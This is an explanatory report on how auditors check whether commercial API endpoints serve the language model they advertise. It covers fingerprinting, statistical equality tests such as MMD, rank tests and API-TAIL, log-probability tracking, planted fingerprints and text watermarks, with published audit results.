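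An audit between September and December 2025 examined three services in depth, chosen for their popularity and range of models. Each advertised the same eight models, making 24 endpoints in total. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap matched 11 of them to a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from its reference fingerprint.

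| Sold as | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Distant match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Distant match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Distant match | Gemma-2-9B |
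| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

The researchers tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up with known models. LLMmap had a false-alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints running the models they were supposed to run would produce less than one failure on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures.

It is much less certain which models the endpoints were really running. Only four of the 11 mismatches point to another developer's model. The other seven point to a related model from the same developer, and two of those are larger than the ones advertised. A reseller has little reason to give GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5-mini, so LLMmap may have confused the two.

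The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, which would be remarkable for such a small model. They may have matched GLM-4-9B only because it was the closest entry in a library that lacked the model they were running. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that a mismatch does not show what the seller intended.

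A match doesn't guarantee good service either. The Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints of all three services matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, against 84% for Google's own endpoint. The researchers suspect the services limited the model's reasoning to save money. They do not extend their findings to the other 14 services. Parikh found a much lower mismatch rate on OpenRouter, 4 out of 96, which suggests that the rate varies widely between markets, although the two studies also used different methods.

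### Missing models, relatives and updates

A closed-set method names a model from its library even when the right one is missing. This matters most for unreleased models, which an outsider's library will almost never contain. Parikh's method assigns an unknown model to its nearest relative, and Parikh has not tested a way to reject such matches. AdaptPrint can reject them by requiring the top candidate to lead the runner-up by a set margin. A larger margin catches more unknown models but rejects more correct identifications.

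Related models are hard to tell apart. The company Writer presents Palmyra X5 as an in-house model and has not said which other model, if any, it built on. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5's answers were as close to those of the open-weight Qwen3 235B as two halves of one model's answers typically are to each other. Parikh found that each model was the other's nearest neighbour. This is good evidence of a connection, but it doesn't prove that Writer started from Qwen's weights. Two models can become similar if one is trained on the other's outputs, or if both are trained on the outputs of the same third model.

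Further training can also hide a real connection between models. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, yet Bruckner found it closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the correct parent model first for only 5 of 22 derived models. AdaptPrint did so in 8 of 12 trials, but those trials covered only two fine-tuned versions of one Llama model.

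An agency that wants to ban a family of open-weight models needs a way to recognize their descendants. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the original model's weights to construct prompts for which one first word is only slightly more likely than another, then tests whether a suspect model favors the same words. Across five original models and 693 altered versions, the method found most descendants and raised almost no false alarms. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the models' answers. It makes small changes to each question and compares how the two models' answers shift, which worked better than earlier methods of this kind on a standard benchmark.

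Most of these accuracy figures depend on the operator treating test questions the same as other requests. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret, but has not tested whether this is enough.

Fingerprints can also go out of date, though Parikh found no sign of drift over periods of weeks to three months. When Parikh asked 14 models the same questions again, their favourite answers were unchanged on 89% of questions, while two smaller samples from a single day agreed on 84%. Bruckner warns that nobody using the one-token method has measured drift over many months, and that verifiers need to refresh their reference answers when a model is updated. Otherwise an honest operator that installs the developer's latest version could fail the test. A verifier can reduce this risk by questioning the developer's own endpoint on the same day as the suspect one.

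## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

A verifier who knows the declared model and holds a reference copy of it has no library to search. The verifier sends prompts to the endpoint, runs the same prompts on the copy, and checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. With P_spec and P_actual standing, as before, for the answer probabilities of the declared model and the endpoint, the test weighs two hypotheses:

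H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x the verifier might draw

H₁: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for at least some of those prompts

The verifier computes a number that grows with the difference between the two sets of answers. The p-value is the probability that an honest endpoint would produce a number at least that large by chance. If the p-value is below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%, the verifier rejects H₀ and flags the endpoint. The false-alarm rate is then 5% only if an honest endpoint behaves exactly like the reference copy, which it rarely does in practice.

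### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) frames the problem this way and proposes a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If the endpoint runs the declared model, its answers should, on average, resemble reference answers as closely as reference answers resemble each other.

To measure resemblance, the test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. This count is the Hamming kernel:

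k(y, w) = Σ_i 1[y_i = w_i]

The bracket equals 1 if the tokens at position i match and 0 if they don't. Let y and y′ be two answers from the reference copy, and w and w′ two from the endpoint. With E for the average over pairs, the discrepancy is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(y, w)]

Suppose two reference answers match at 6 of 50 positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 5. The discrepancy is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. To check whether 2 is unusually large, the verifier can pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recompute the discrepancy, repeating this 1,000 times. If 30 of the random splits give 2 or more, the p-value is 3%.

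Gao and colleagues tested models with 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia snippet, and collected about ten continuations per prompt. Their test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. Commercial endpoints return text rather than tokens, so an audit of one has to compare characters, which is harder. When comparing characters, the test always distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from models of other families, but distinguished it from the larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

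In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. All of the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. (One of the three researchers co-founded Together, which did not see the results before publication.) The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. This doesn't show that Perplexity served another model, because its answers were less varied than the reference answers, which a different sampling setting could have caused.

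The test loses most of its power when the operator substitutes only some answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from an 8-bit copy of it. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected a substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it does when the endpoint serves only the original model.

### Ranking each answer among a hundred others

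Few ordinary users ask the same question ten times, so an operator could notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) avoids this repetition by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. The test takes 100 prompts from real conversations and runs each one 100 times on the reference copy.

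The test gives every answer a score for how unlikely the reference copy finds it. At each position, the copy orders its whole vocabulary from the likeliest token to the least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the place that the answer's actual tokens hold in that order, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores zero. The verifier then finds where the endpoint's answer to prompt i falls among the m reference answers:

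r_i = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U_i × number of ties) / m

U_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 70 of 100 reference answers score lower, 4 tie and U_i is 0.5, then r_i is 0.72. When the endpoint runs the declared model, r_i is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the ranks depart from that even spread:

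ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_(i) is the i-th smallest rank. If the endpoint serves the model it names, the statistic exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time.

In most of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the rank test was more powerful than the older maximum mean discrepancy test. It was also less easily misled by formatting. One host of a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and caused the older test to flag the host every time. Once the researchers put the space back, the older test flagged the host 21% of the time, close to the rank test's 19%.

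### Honest endpoints that fail

A missing space is a trivial example of how a host's setup can differ from the reference copy's. Hosts choose their own temperatures and cut-offs for unlikely tokens. Some add a default system prompt, and some apply penalties that make a model less likely to repeat words. Hosts seldom document these choices. Each one changes the answers, so an honest host's answers can differ from the reference copy's on every prompt.

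*KBF* measured the effect by running several tests on five models behind six setups, such as a customer support role or a finance compliance role. The maximum mean discrepancy test caught all 60 substitutions, but it also flagged honest endpoints in 29 of 30 trials. Two fingerprinting tools, LLMmap and the synonym method of Shao and colleagues, flagged honest endpoints in 19 and 23 of the 30 trials, respectively. The earlier part of a conversation can also matter. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which deals with models swapped partway through a conversation, a discrepancy test with fresh reference answers flagged honest endpoints for all nine models.

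The remedy is to widen the definition of honesty. Instead of one reference distribution, the verifier draws up a set C of legitimate configurations, and the null hypothesis becomes

H₀: for some configuration c in C, P_actual(y|x) = P_spec,c(y|x) for every prompt x

Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. The verifier may flag an endpoint only if its answers fit none of the configurations. Gao and colleagues already allowed for two configurations (full precision and 16-bit weights). *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 16 to 19, covering a default system prompt and different temperatures, cut-offs, penalties and numerical precisions.

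They applied the same allowance to versions of the two older tests, and both had a power of zero with 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted. A separate check with ten answers per prompt, closer to Gao and colleagues' design, also found zero power against two substitute models, even when they supplied 25% of the answers. The discrepancy test therefore flagged nearly every endpoint under a narrow definition of honesty and none under a broad one.

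The arithmetic of the rank test shows why. Suppose an honest host uses a lower temperature, so that its 200 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 instead of between 0 and 1. That gives an ω² of about 2.7, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than that to avoid flagging the host. If a dishonest host answers 10% of requests with another model, and those answers all rank at the very top while the other ranks spread evenly, ω² is only about 0.7 and the test misses the substitution. An answer far stranger than anything the declared model would write also gets the same rank, 1, as one slightly stranger than the 100 reference answers.

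The developers of a rival test ran these adapted versions of the older tests. A verifier who knows the endpoint's exact settings can also use far fewer configurations and keep more statistical power. An auditor with a contract may be able to insist on getting those settings, but a customer usually can't.

### Counting the answers that stay surprising

API-TAIL is designed to tell partial substitution apart from changes in sampling settings. Changing the temperature or a penalty shifts all of an endpoint's answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that are very unlike the declared model's. The test therefore removes the common shift first and then counts the answers that still stand out. It needs only one answer per prompt, but the verifier must have the declared model's weights.

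The verifier feeds each answer through the reference copy to obtain the probability of every possible token at every position t. The surprisal of the token that actually appears is

s_t(T) = −ln q_t,T(y_t)

where q_t,T is the copy's probability distribution at temperature T. Let H_t(T) be the average surprisal the copy would expect at that position and σ_t²(T) its variance. An answer's standardized score is then

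z(T) = Σ_t [s_t(T) − H_t(T)] / √(Σ_t σ_t²(T))

A score of 0 means that the answer is as surprising as the copy's own answers are on average, and a score of 3 means that it is three standard deviations more surprising. If the copy had two options at each position of a 30-token answer, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it would choose the less likely option an average of 6 times. An answer with 6 of the less likely tokens would therefore score 0, and one with 13 would score about 3.2.

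Next comes temperature alignment. The verifier tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

T̂ = the T that minimizes |Σ_r z_r(T)|

where r runs over the answers. If the host quietly uses a higher temperature than the verifier asked for, this step absorbs most of the effect. The last step counts the answers that are still surprising:

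K = number of answers with z_r(T̂) > 3

The endpoint fails if K is greater than a threshold τ. To set τ, the verifier runs the reference copy under each configuration in C and simulates many honest audits. For each configuration, it finds the count that only 5% of those audits exceed, and τ is the largest of these counts. In the experiments, τ was between 5 and 8 for 200 answers.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that sold Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, two open-weight models, through OpenRouter. They considered these endpoints honest because of the hosts' documentation and a short check that each obeyed the temperature setting. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To measure how often the test detects substitution, they mixed real answers from other models with answers from their own copy of the declared one. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, the test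 detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip.

| Declared model and answer length | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
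| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96% | 100% | 100% |

*Power of API-TAIL with 200 requests, from Mei and colleagues.*

The table's third row shows the clearest failure. Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the declared model, and the test never detected it when its answers came from the developer's own platform and made up 10% of the total. Doubling the number of requests did not help. The same release was much easier to detect when it came from another host, so detection depends on how the substitute is served as well as on which model it is. Serving an old version as the new one is also one of the more likely substitutions, since an operator may not have updated its servers.

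The result also depends on which configurations the verifier includes. When C left out the penalty settings, the false-alarm rate for short Qwen answers rose to 26.9% at the endpoint run by the model's developer. One host, which Mei and colleagues did not count among the 26, openly adds its own system prompt. It failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### One audit from start to finish

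Suppose a host sells Qwen3.8-27B but answers 10% of requests with the previous release. The verifier sends 200 ordinary prompts, such as coding questions and requests for advice, and receives about 180 answers from the declared model and 20 from the previous release. It scores all 200 with the reference copy and fits the temperature. The substituted answers raise the fitted temperature slightly. It averaged 0.87 in the experiments with long answers, compared with 0.85 for honest traffic.

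Assume that after alignment 0.5% of the declared model's answers and 30% of the old model's score above 3. The expected count is

180 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.30 = 6.9

The threshold for this model and answer length is 5 surprising answers, so an endpoint that gives 7 fails. The count varies between audits, however. At these rates it exceeds 5 in only 69% of audits, and the same dishonest host passes the other 31%. An honest host would fail fewer than one audit in 1,000 at these rates. The two rates are invented, but Mei and colleagues also measured a power of 69% for this substitute from the outside host.

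At 5% substitution, the expected count falls to about 4, which is below the threshold, so most audits miss the substitution. Sending 400 requests instead of 200 raises the measured detection rate at 10% substitution from 69% to 93%.

A failed audit means the answers do not fit the declared model under any configuration the verifier allowed for. The host may have used another model, or run the declared model in a configuration the verifier did not consider. How likely a violation is after one failure also depends on how common violations are among hosts.

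### Quantized copies

Text-based tests are poor at detecting quantization. Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's power, or how often it detects a substitution, over shares of substituted answers from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the average was between 39% and 64%. For 8-bit copies it was 5%, 5% and 13%, so the test did no better than chance on two of the three models. The maximum mean discrepancy test averaged between 4% and 16% on the 8-bit copies.

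Benchmark scores don't help much in detecting quantized copies either. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and that its 8-bit copy answered 77.8%. On a set of mathematics problems, both scored 35.6%. API-TAIL isn't meant to catch such copies, because its list of legitimate configurations includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. If a rule forbids undisclosed quantization, the verifier needs more than the text of the answers.

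### Tests on token probabilities

Log probabilities carry much more information than text, because they reveal how close the model came to choosing other tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. The verifier repeats this several times in each of two periods, or at each of two endpoints, and averages the log probability of every token that appears. The test statistic is the average gap:

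S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i⁽¹⁾ − ā_i⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and ā_i⁽¹⁾ and ā_i⁽²⁾ are token i's two averages. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.12, S is 0.10. Shuffling the replies between the two groups gives the p-value, as in the discrepancy test.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their test scored 0.915, while an older test, the maximum mean discrepancy, scored 0.670. Their test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Using it to check an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the older test.

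The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the served version to stay the same. No host confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, while xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Without confirmation, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 came from new weights and how many from new chips or software.

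Numerical noise makes it hard to tell whether an endpoint serves the model it names. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the rounding in each calculation. Requests may also run on different kinds of chips. GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the same one-letter prompt therefore fluctuated from hour to hour. Differences between two companies' systems are larger. When Cai and colleagues asked for the most likely token at every step, which should remove all randomness, the commercial endpoints' answers did not exactly match those from the researchers' own copies of the models on any of 100 prompts.

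In the first version of their paper, Cai and colleagues called log probabilities the strongest software evidence available, but the abstract of their later version states that noise in production systems defeats methods that rely on them. Chauvin and colleagues' results don't really contradict this, because they mostly compared an endpoint with its own past, where the noise stays much the same. A verifier comparing an endpoint with a copy on different hardware has to tolerate larger differences in the probabilities, and quantizing a model can change them by less than that. Token probabilities are therefore better evidence that an endpoint has changed than that it is running the right model.

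Many operators also withhold log probabilities. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned them, and those endpoints gave them for between 5 and 20 tokens. Operators can restrict access further at any time. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

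### When the operator recognizes the test

None of these tests can expose an operator that recognizes every test request and answers it with the declared model. Recognizing only some test requests also weakens the tests. If an operator uses a substitute model for 10% of answers but recognizes half of the test requests and answers those with the declared model, the verifier sees a substitution rate of 5%. In the example of the old Qwen release, this reduces API-TAIL's power from 69% to 19%.

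Published benchmark questions are the easiest tests for an operator to recognize, followed by prompts that arrive many times in identical form. A one-letter prompt that asks for one token and its log probabilities costs little but hardly looks like normal use. The rank test and API-TAIL send ordinary users' prompts, each only once, so they are much harder to recognize. But Zhu and colleagues warn that they have not tested their method against an operator who knows exactly how it works.

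A verifier can also keep changing the questions. *KBF* generates new ones for each reference model, and a language model can then reword them. The method caught every substitution in the trial and raised no false alarms in four different formats, including single questions without any fixed instructions. Natural wording doesn't help if the operator chooses which model to serve based on something else, such as the customer's account or the time of day, so the verifier's requests need to resemble ordinary traffic in those respects too.

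### Models without a reference copy

Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as Claude or GPT, so they cannot run the rank test or API-TAIL on them. The best substitute for a reference copy is the developer's own endpoint. A verifier can check a reseller by sending both endpoints the same questions and comparing the answers, trusting that the developer's endpoint serves the real model.

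*KBF* asks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what the model knows. It keeps only the questions to which the developer's endpoint gives the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong, since a repeatable mistake is also a good sign of identity. The verifier asks these questions again to see how often the endpoint disagrees with itself, and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate, p₀. If a reseller then gives k different answers to n questions, the p-value is

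Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of 224 questions, which puts p₀ at about 4.4%. A reselling platform whose answers differed on 5.4% of the questions passed, while another whose answers differed on 13.4% failed.

Across 16 models, *KBF* caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 44 trials without a substitution, though a true false alarm rate of up to about 7% could still produce that result. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67. On six reselling platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints failed the test, and 6 of those 7 were sold as Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two price levels, the cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version failed on one. Substitution was harder to detect when the substitute answered only some requests.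 *KBF* had a 95% chance of detecting it only when the substitute answered at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five simple multiple-choice requests, such as picking a number or a colour, and send each one 50 times. They compare the two endpoints' answers to each request with a standard chi-squared test, which yields five p-values, and combine these with the formula

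T = (1/5) Σ_j tan[π(½ − p_j)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The formula gives most weight to the smallest p-value. If four requests show nothing (p_j = 0.5) and one gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one revealing request is enough. For four models studied in detail, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the method gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time when the settings matched, and an audit cost under five cents. In simulations, the method could also estimate the share of requests served by a substitute model. When the true share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000.

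However, the test was unreliable when endpoints used different settings. An instruction to answer in a certain style or reply in a data format made DeepSeek endpoints that served the model they named fail at least 99% of the time. False alarms were less common with Claude, but small changes such as a neutral system prompt still caused them in up to 31% of audits. Resellers often add instructions, so a failed test is a reason to ask about settings before alleging substitution.

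None of these tests check the developer, because they use its own endpoint as the reference. If Anthropic or OpenAI served a different model under an old name, outsiders could still compare the endpoint's answers with its earlier ones, or with those of the same model sold through a cloud partner. Either comparison can reveal a difference, but not if the developer changed the model on every service before outsiders first recorded its answers.

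Reference answers that an auditor saves during an evaluation close part of that gap, if the auditor could be sure which weights produced them. They are enough for the maximum mean discrepancy test, *KBF* and Miao and colleagues' method. The rank test and API-TAIL need the model itself, because they compute the probability of every token in new answers. A regulator that can demand the weights of a closed model, as the European Commission can, could run those two tests on its own copy.

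## Watermarks and fingerprints planted in advance

The tests described so far rely on how a model happens to behave, but a developer can also make its models easier to recognize by adding a mark before release. A planted fingerprint is a secret question and answer that the developer trains into the weights. It identifies a model, and the verifier has to query that model to check it. A watermark identifies output instead. It is a statistical signal that the serving software puts into generated text, so the verifier can check it with only a key and a piece of text, wherever the text turned up.

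### Training in a secret answer

Early planted fingerprints were easy to spot. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reproduces one in which the tester asks the model to decrypt a jumble of Chinese, Japanese and Cyrillic characters, with a hint that this is a fingerprint message. The marked model replies that the message is the Japanese word for hedgehog. Other models are very unlikely to give that answer, but a host can easily recognize the question and refuse to answer it.

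*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ordinary English prompts with sensible but uncommon answers. A random word would be distinctive, but teaching a model to say it after a normal prompt distorts the weights and lowers benchmark scores. The obvious answer would do no damage, but other models would give it too. To choose an answer, the method ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the top ones that together hold 80% of the probability, and draws one of the next three at random. On average, the original model gave the chosen token a probability of 1.4%.

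The developer then fine-tunes the model on these pairs until it gives the planted answers. To limit side effects, the developer mixes in text from the original model and pulls the weights back toward their old values after each step. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B this way without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. When they used natural prompts and random answers instead, the scores fell sharply after 256 fingerprints.

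Most of these fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning. After the researchers trained marked models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, 77% of 1,024 fingerprints still worked, as did more than 60% of 8,192. Without the measures against side effects, 97% of the 1,024 survived, but the benchmark score dropped from 61.1 to 58.0. With those measures, only 9% of fingerprints with random answers survived.

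Merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, is a separate risk because the other models never learned the secret answers. Nasery and colleagues list it among the threats an owner has to counter. The survival rates above cover only fine-tuning, so they may not hold for merged models.

### Proving a match

An unrelated model will sometimes give a planted answer by luck. If the owner drew each answer at random from k candidates and kept the draw secret, such a model will match at most 1/k of the answers on average. With M questions and a threshold of m matches, where m is greater than M/k, the false-alarm rate is at most

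exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²]

Suppose the owner asks 100 questions, each with an answer drawn in advance from three candidates, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The owner then needs 52 matches. If 60% of the fingerprints have survived, the test succeeds about 96% of the time.

If only 40% of the answers survive a merge, 100 questions will usually produce far fewer than the 52 matches the owner needs. With 2,000 questions, the owner needs 750 matches and can expect about 800. But if fewer than a third of the answers survive, adding questions doesn't help. Drawing each answer from ten candidates instead of three would lower that limit to a tenth, and Nasery and colleagues found that benchmark scores held up with as many as ten.

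A host that sees the questions can block them next time, so the researchers assume that each fingerprint works only once. A model with 8,192 fingerprints has enough for 81 tests of 100 questions each.

To prove ownership without exposing the unused fingerprints, the owner can hash each question-answer pair separately before releasing the model. Adding random characters to each pair before hashing it keeps anyone from guessing the pair from its hash. The owner then deposits the dated list of hashes with a third party. In a dispute, the owner reveals only the pairs used in that test, and anyone can check them against the list.

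An owner that licenses a model to several hosts can also find out whose copy has leaked by planting each fingerprint in a random selection of copies. If there are 2,048 fingerprints and each copy has a 24.3% chance of receiving any given one, a copy holds about 498, and any two copies share about 121. The owner asks the leaked model the question for every fingerprint and looks for the copy whose fingerprints best match the answers. In Nasery and colleagues' experiments, this almost always identified at least one of the copies involved when three hosts had pooled theirs, provided there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total.

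These methods are much less reliable when the host tries to defeat them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that such a host can almost completely evade most of ten recent fingerprinting schemes.

Planted fingerprints are more useful to a model owner who distrusts a host than to a regulator who distrusts the developer, because the developer knows the questions that reveal the fingerprint and can train the same answers into any model. Fingerprints also survive fine-tuning, so finding one does not show that the served model is the unaltered one that an auditor tested.

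### False claims of ownership

The limit of 1/k holds only if the owner drew the answers at random, without looking at the accused model. A dishonest claimant could search another company's model for unusual answers and present them as planted fingerprints. A dated list of hashes rules this out only if the list is older than the accused model.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) warn in *SELF* that some specially constructed prompts draw the same answer from models that different developers trained independently. A claimant could deposit such prompts in advance and later get the expected answers from a model that was not derived from the claimant's. A judge can reduce this risk by testing the same prompts on several unrelated models.

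Zhang and colleagues avoid prompts altogether and compare weights. Their method looks at two tables of numbers in each layer, W_Q and W_K, which govern how strongly the model relates each token to the others. Someone who copies a model can disguise these tables without changing its answers, for example by multiplying one by a matrix C and the other by a matching inverse. The disguise cancels out in the product:

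(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The method summarizes this product, and a similar one, as lists of characteristic numbers (singular values and eigenvalues) that change very little when someone changes the weights slightly. If two models have very similar lists, one probably descends from the other. In tests that included Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the method still recognized models after quantization, fine-tuning and the removal of some weights. It requires the weights of both models, so it suits a regulator or court that can demand them.

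### Green lists

The best-known text watermark divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure. Before each new token, the serving software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to seed a random number generator. The generator colours a share γ of the vocabulary green, and the software adds a fixed amount δ to the raw score of every green token. If the green tokens together had a probability of G, at a temperature of 1 they now have

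G′ = G e^δ / (G e^δ + 1 − G)

For example, with G = 50% and δ = 0.62, the model picks a green token 65% of the time. If only one word makes sense and it is red, G might be 1%. G′ is then still below 2%, so the watermark has almost no effect.

Anyone with the key can recompute the colours and count the green tokens, without running the model. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the test statistic is

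z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If a watermark marks half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) ≈ 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2, a score that about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach. That is convincing for a single suspicious text, but a verifier who scans a million human-written texts at this threshold should expect about 11 false alarms.

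*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score raises more false alarms in practice than the formula implies. As a remedy, it describes colouring each token by an independent coin flip, instead of fixing the exact size of the green list, and using an exact binomial test.

The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. At the same 65% share of green tokens, z is 2.1 for 50 tokens and 8.5 for 800. Paraphrasing weakens the signal more than the number of changed words suggests, because each token's colour also depends on the tokens before it. If the colour depends on just one earlier token and an editor replaces 30% of the tokens at random, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the pairs remain intact, and z for the 200-token text drops from 4.2 to about 2.1.

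### SynthID-Text

A green list changes the odds of each word, while SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi can recognize the sequence afterwards.

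SynthID-Text picks each token through a small tournament. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates using the model's normal probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The candidate with the higher number wins, and the software breaks ties at random. Averaged over many contexts, each token wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it anyway. But if the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a 1 three quarters of the time, compared with half the time in unmarked text. Let c = Σ p_i² be the chance that both candidates are the same token. The expected share of 1s is then

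½ + ¼(1 − c)

In one of Anthropic's examples, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey". If these are the only options and are equally likely, c is ½ and the share of 1s rises to 62.5%. In a sentence about Newton's most famous work, the word after "Principia" is almost certainly "Mathematica", so c is close to 1 and the share stays near 50%. The full method adds more rounds, each with its own 0s and 1s, to strengthen the signal. The mark is still weak in code, factual passages and lightly proofread text, where the model has few choices.

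Google DeepMind tried the watermark on some of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of the method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, 19 Claude models supported it by early December, including when customers reach them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if the customer changes the temperature or other sampling settings.

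### Why a watermark rarely identifies the model

Anthropic says its key can show only how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text and cannot identify which Claude model was used. A reseller could therefore sell answers from the small Haiku 4.5 as Opus 5.5 without the watermark revealing it.

The operator also controls the watermark, so it can switch it off or put the same mark on another model's output. Anyone who downloads open weights can run them with software that adds no watermark. Internal deployment is even harder to verify this way, because the verifier usually has no text to test.

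Text may lack a watermark for many reasons, such as heavy editing or short length, but a verifier who requests the text directly can rule out most of them. Most of the resold endpoints that failed the *KBF* audit were sold as Claude. To test one, a verifier could request several long essays at the default settings and submit them unedited to Anthropic's detector. If none carried the watermark, the verifier would have good reason to doubt that Claude wrote them. Even if all of them did, the reseller might still be using another model for other customers.

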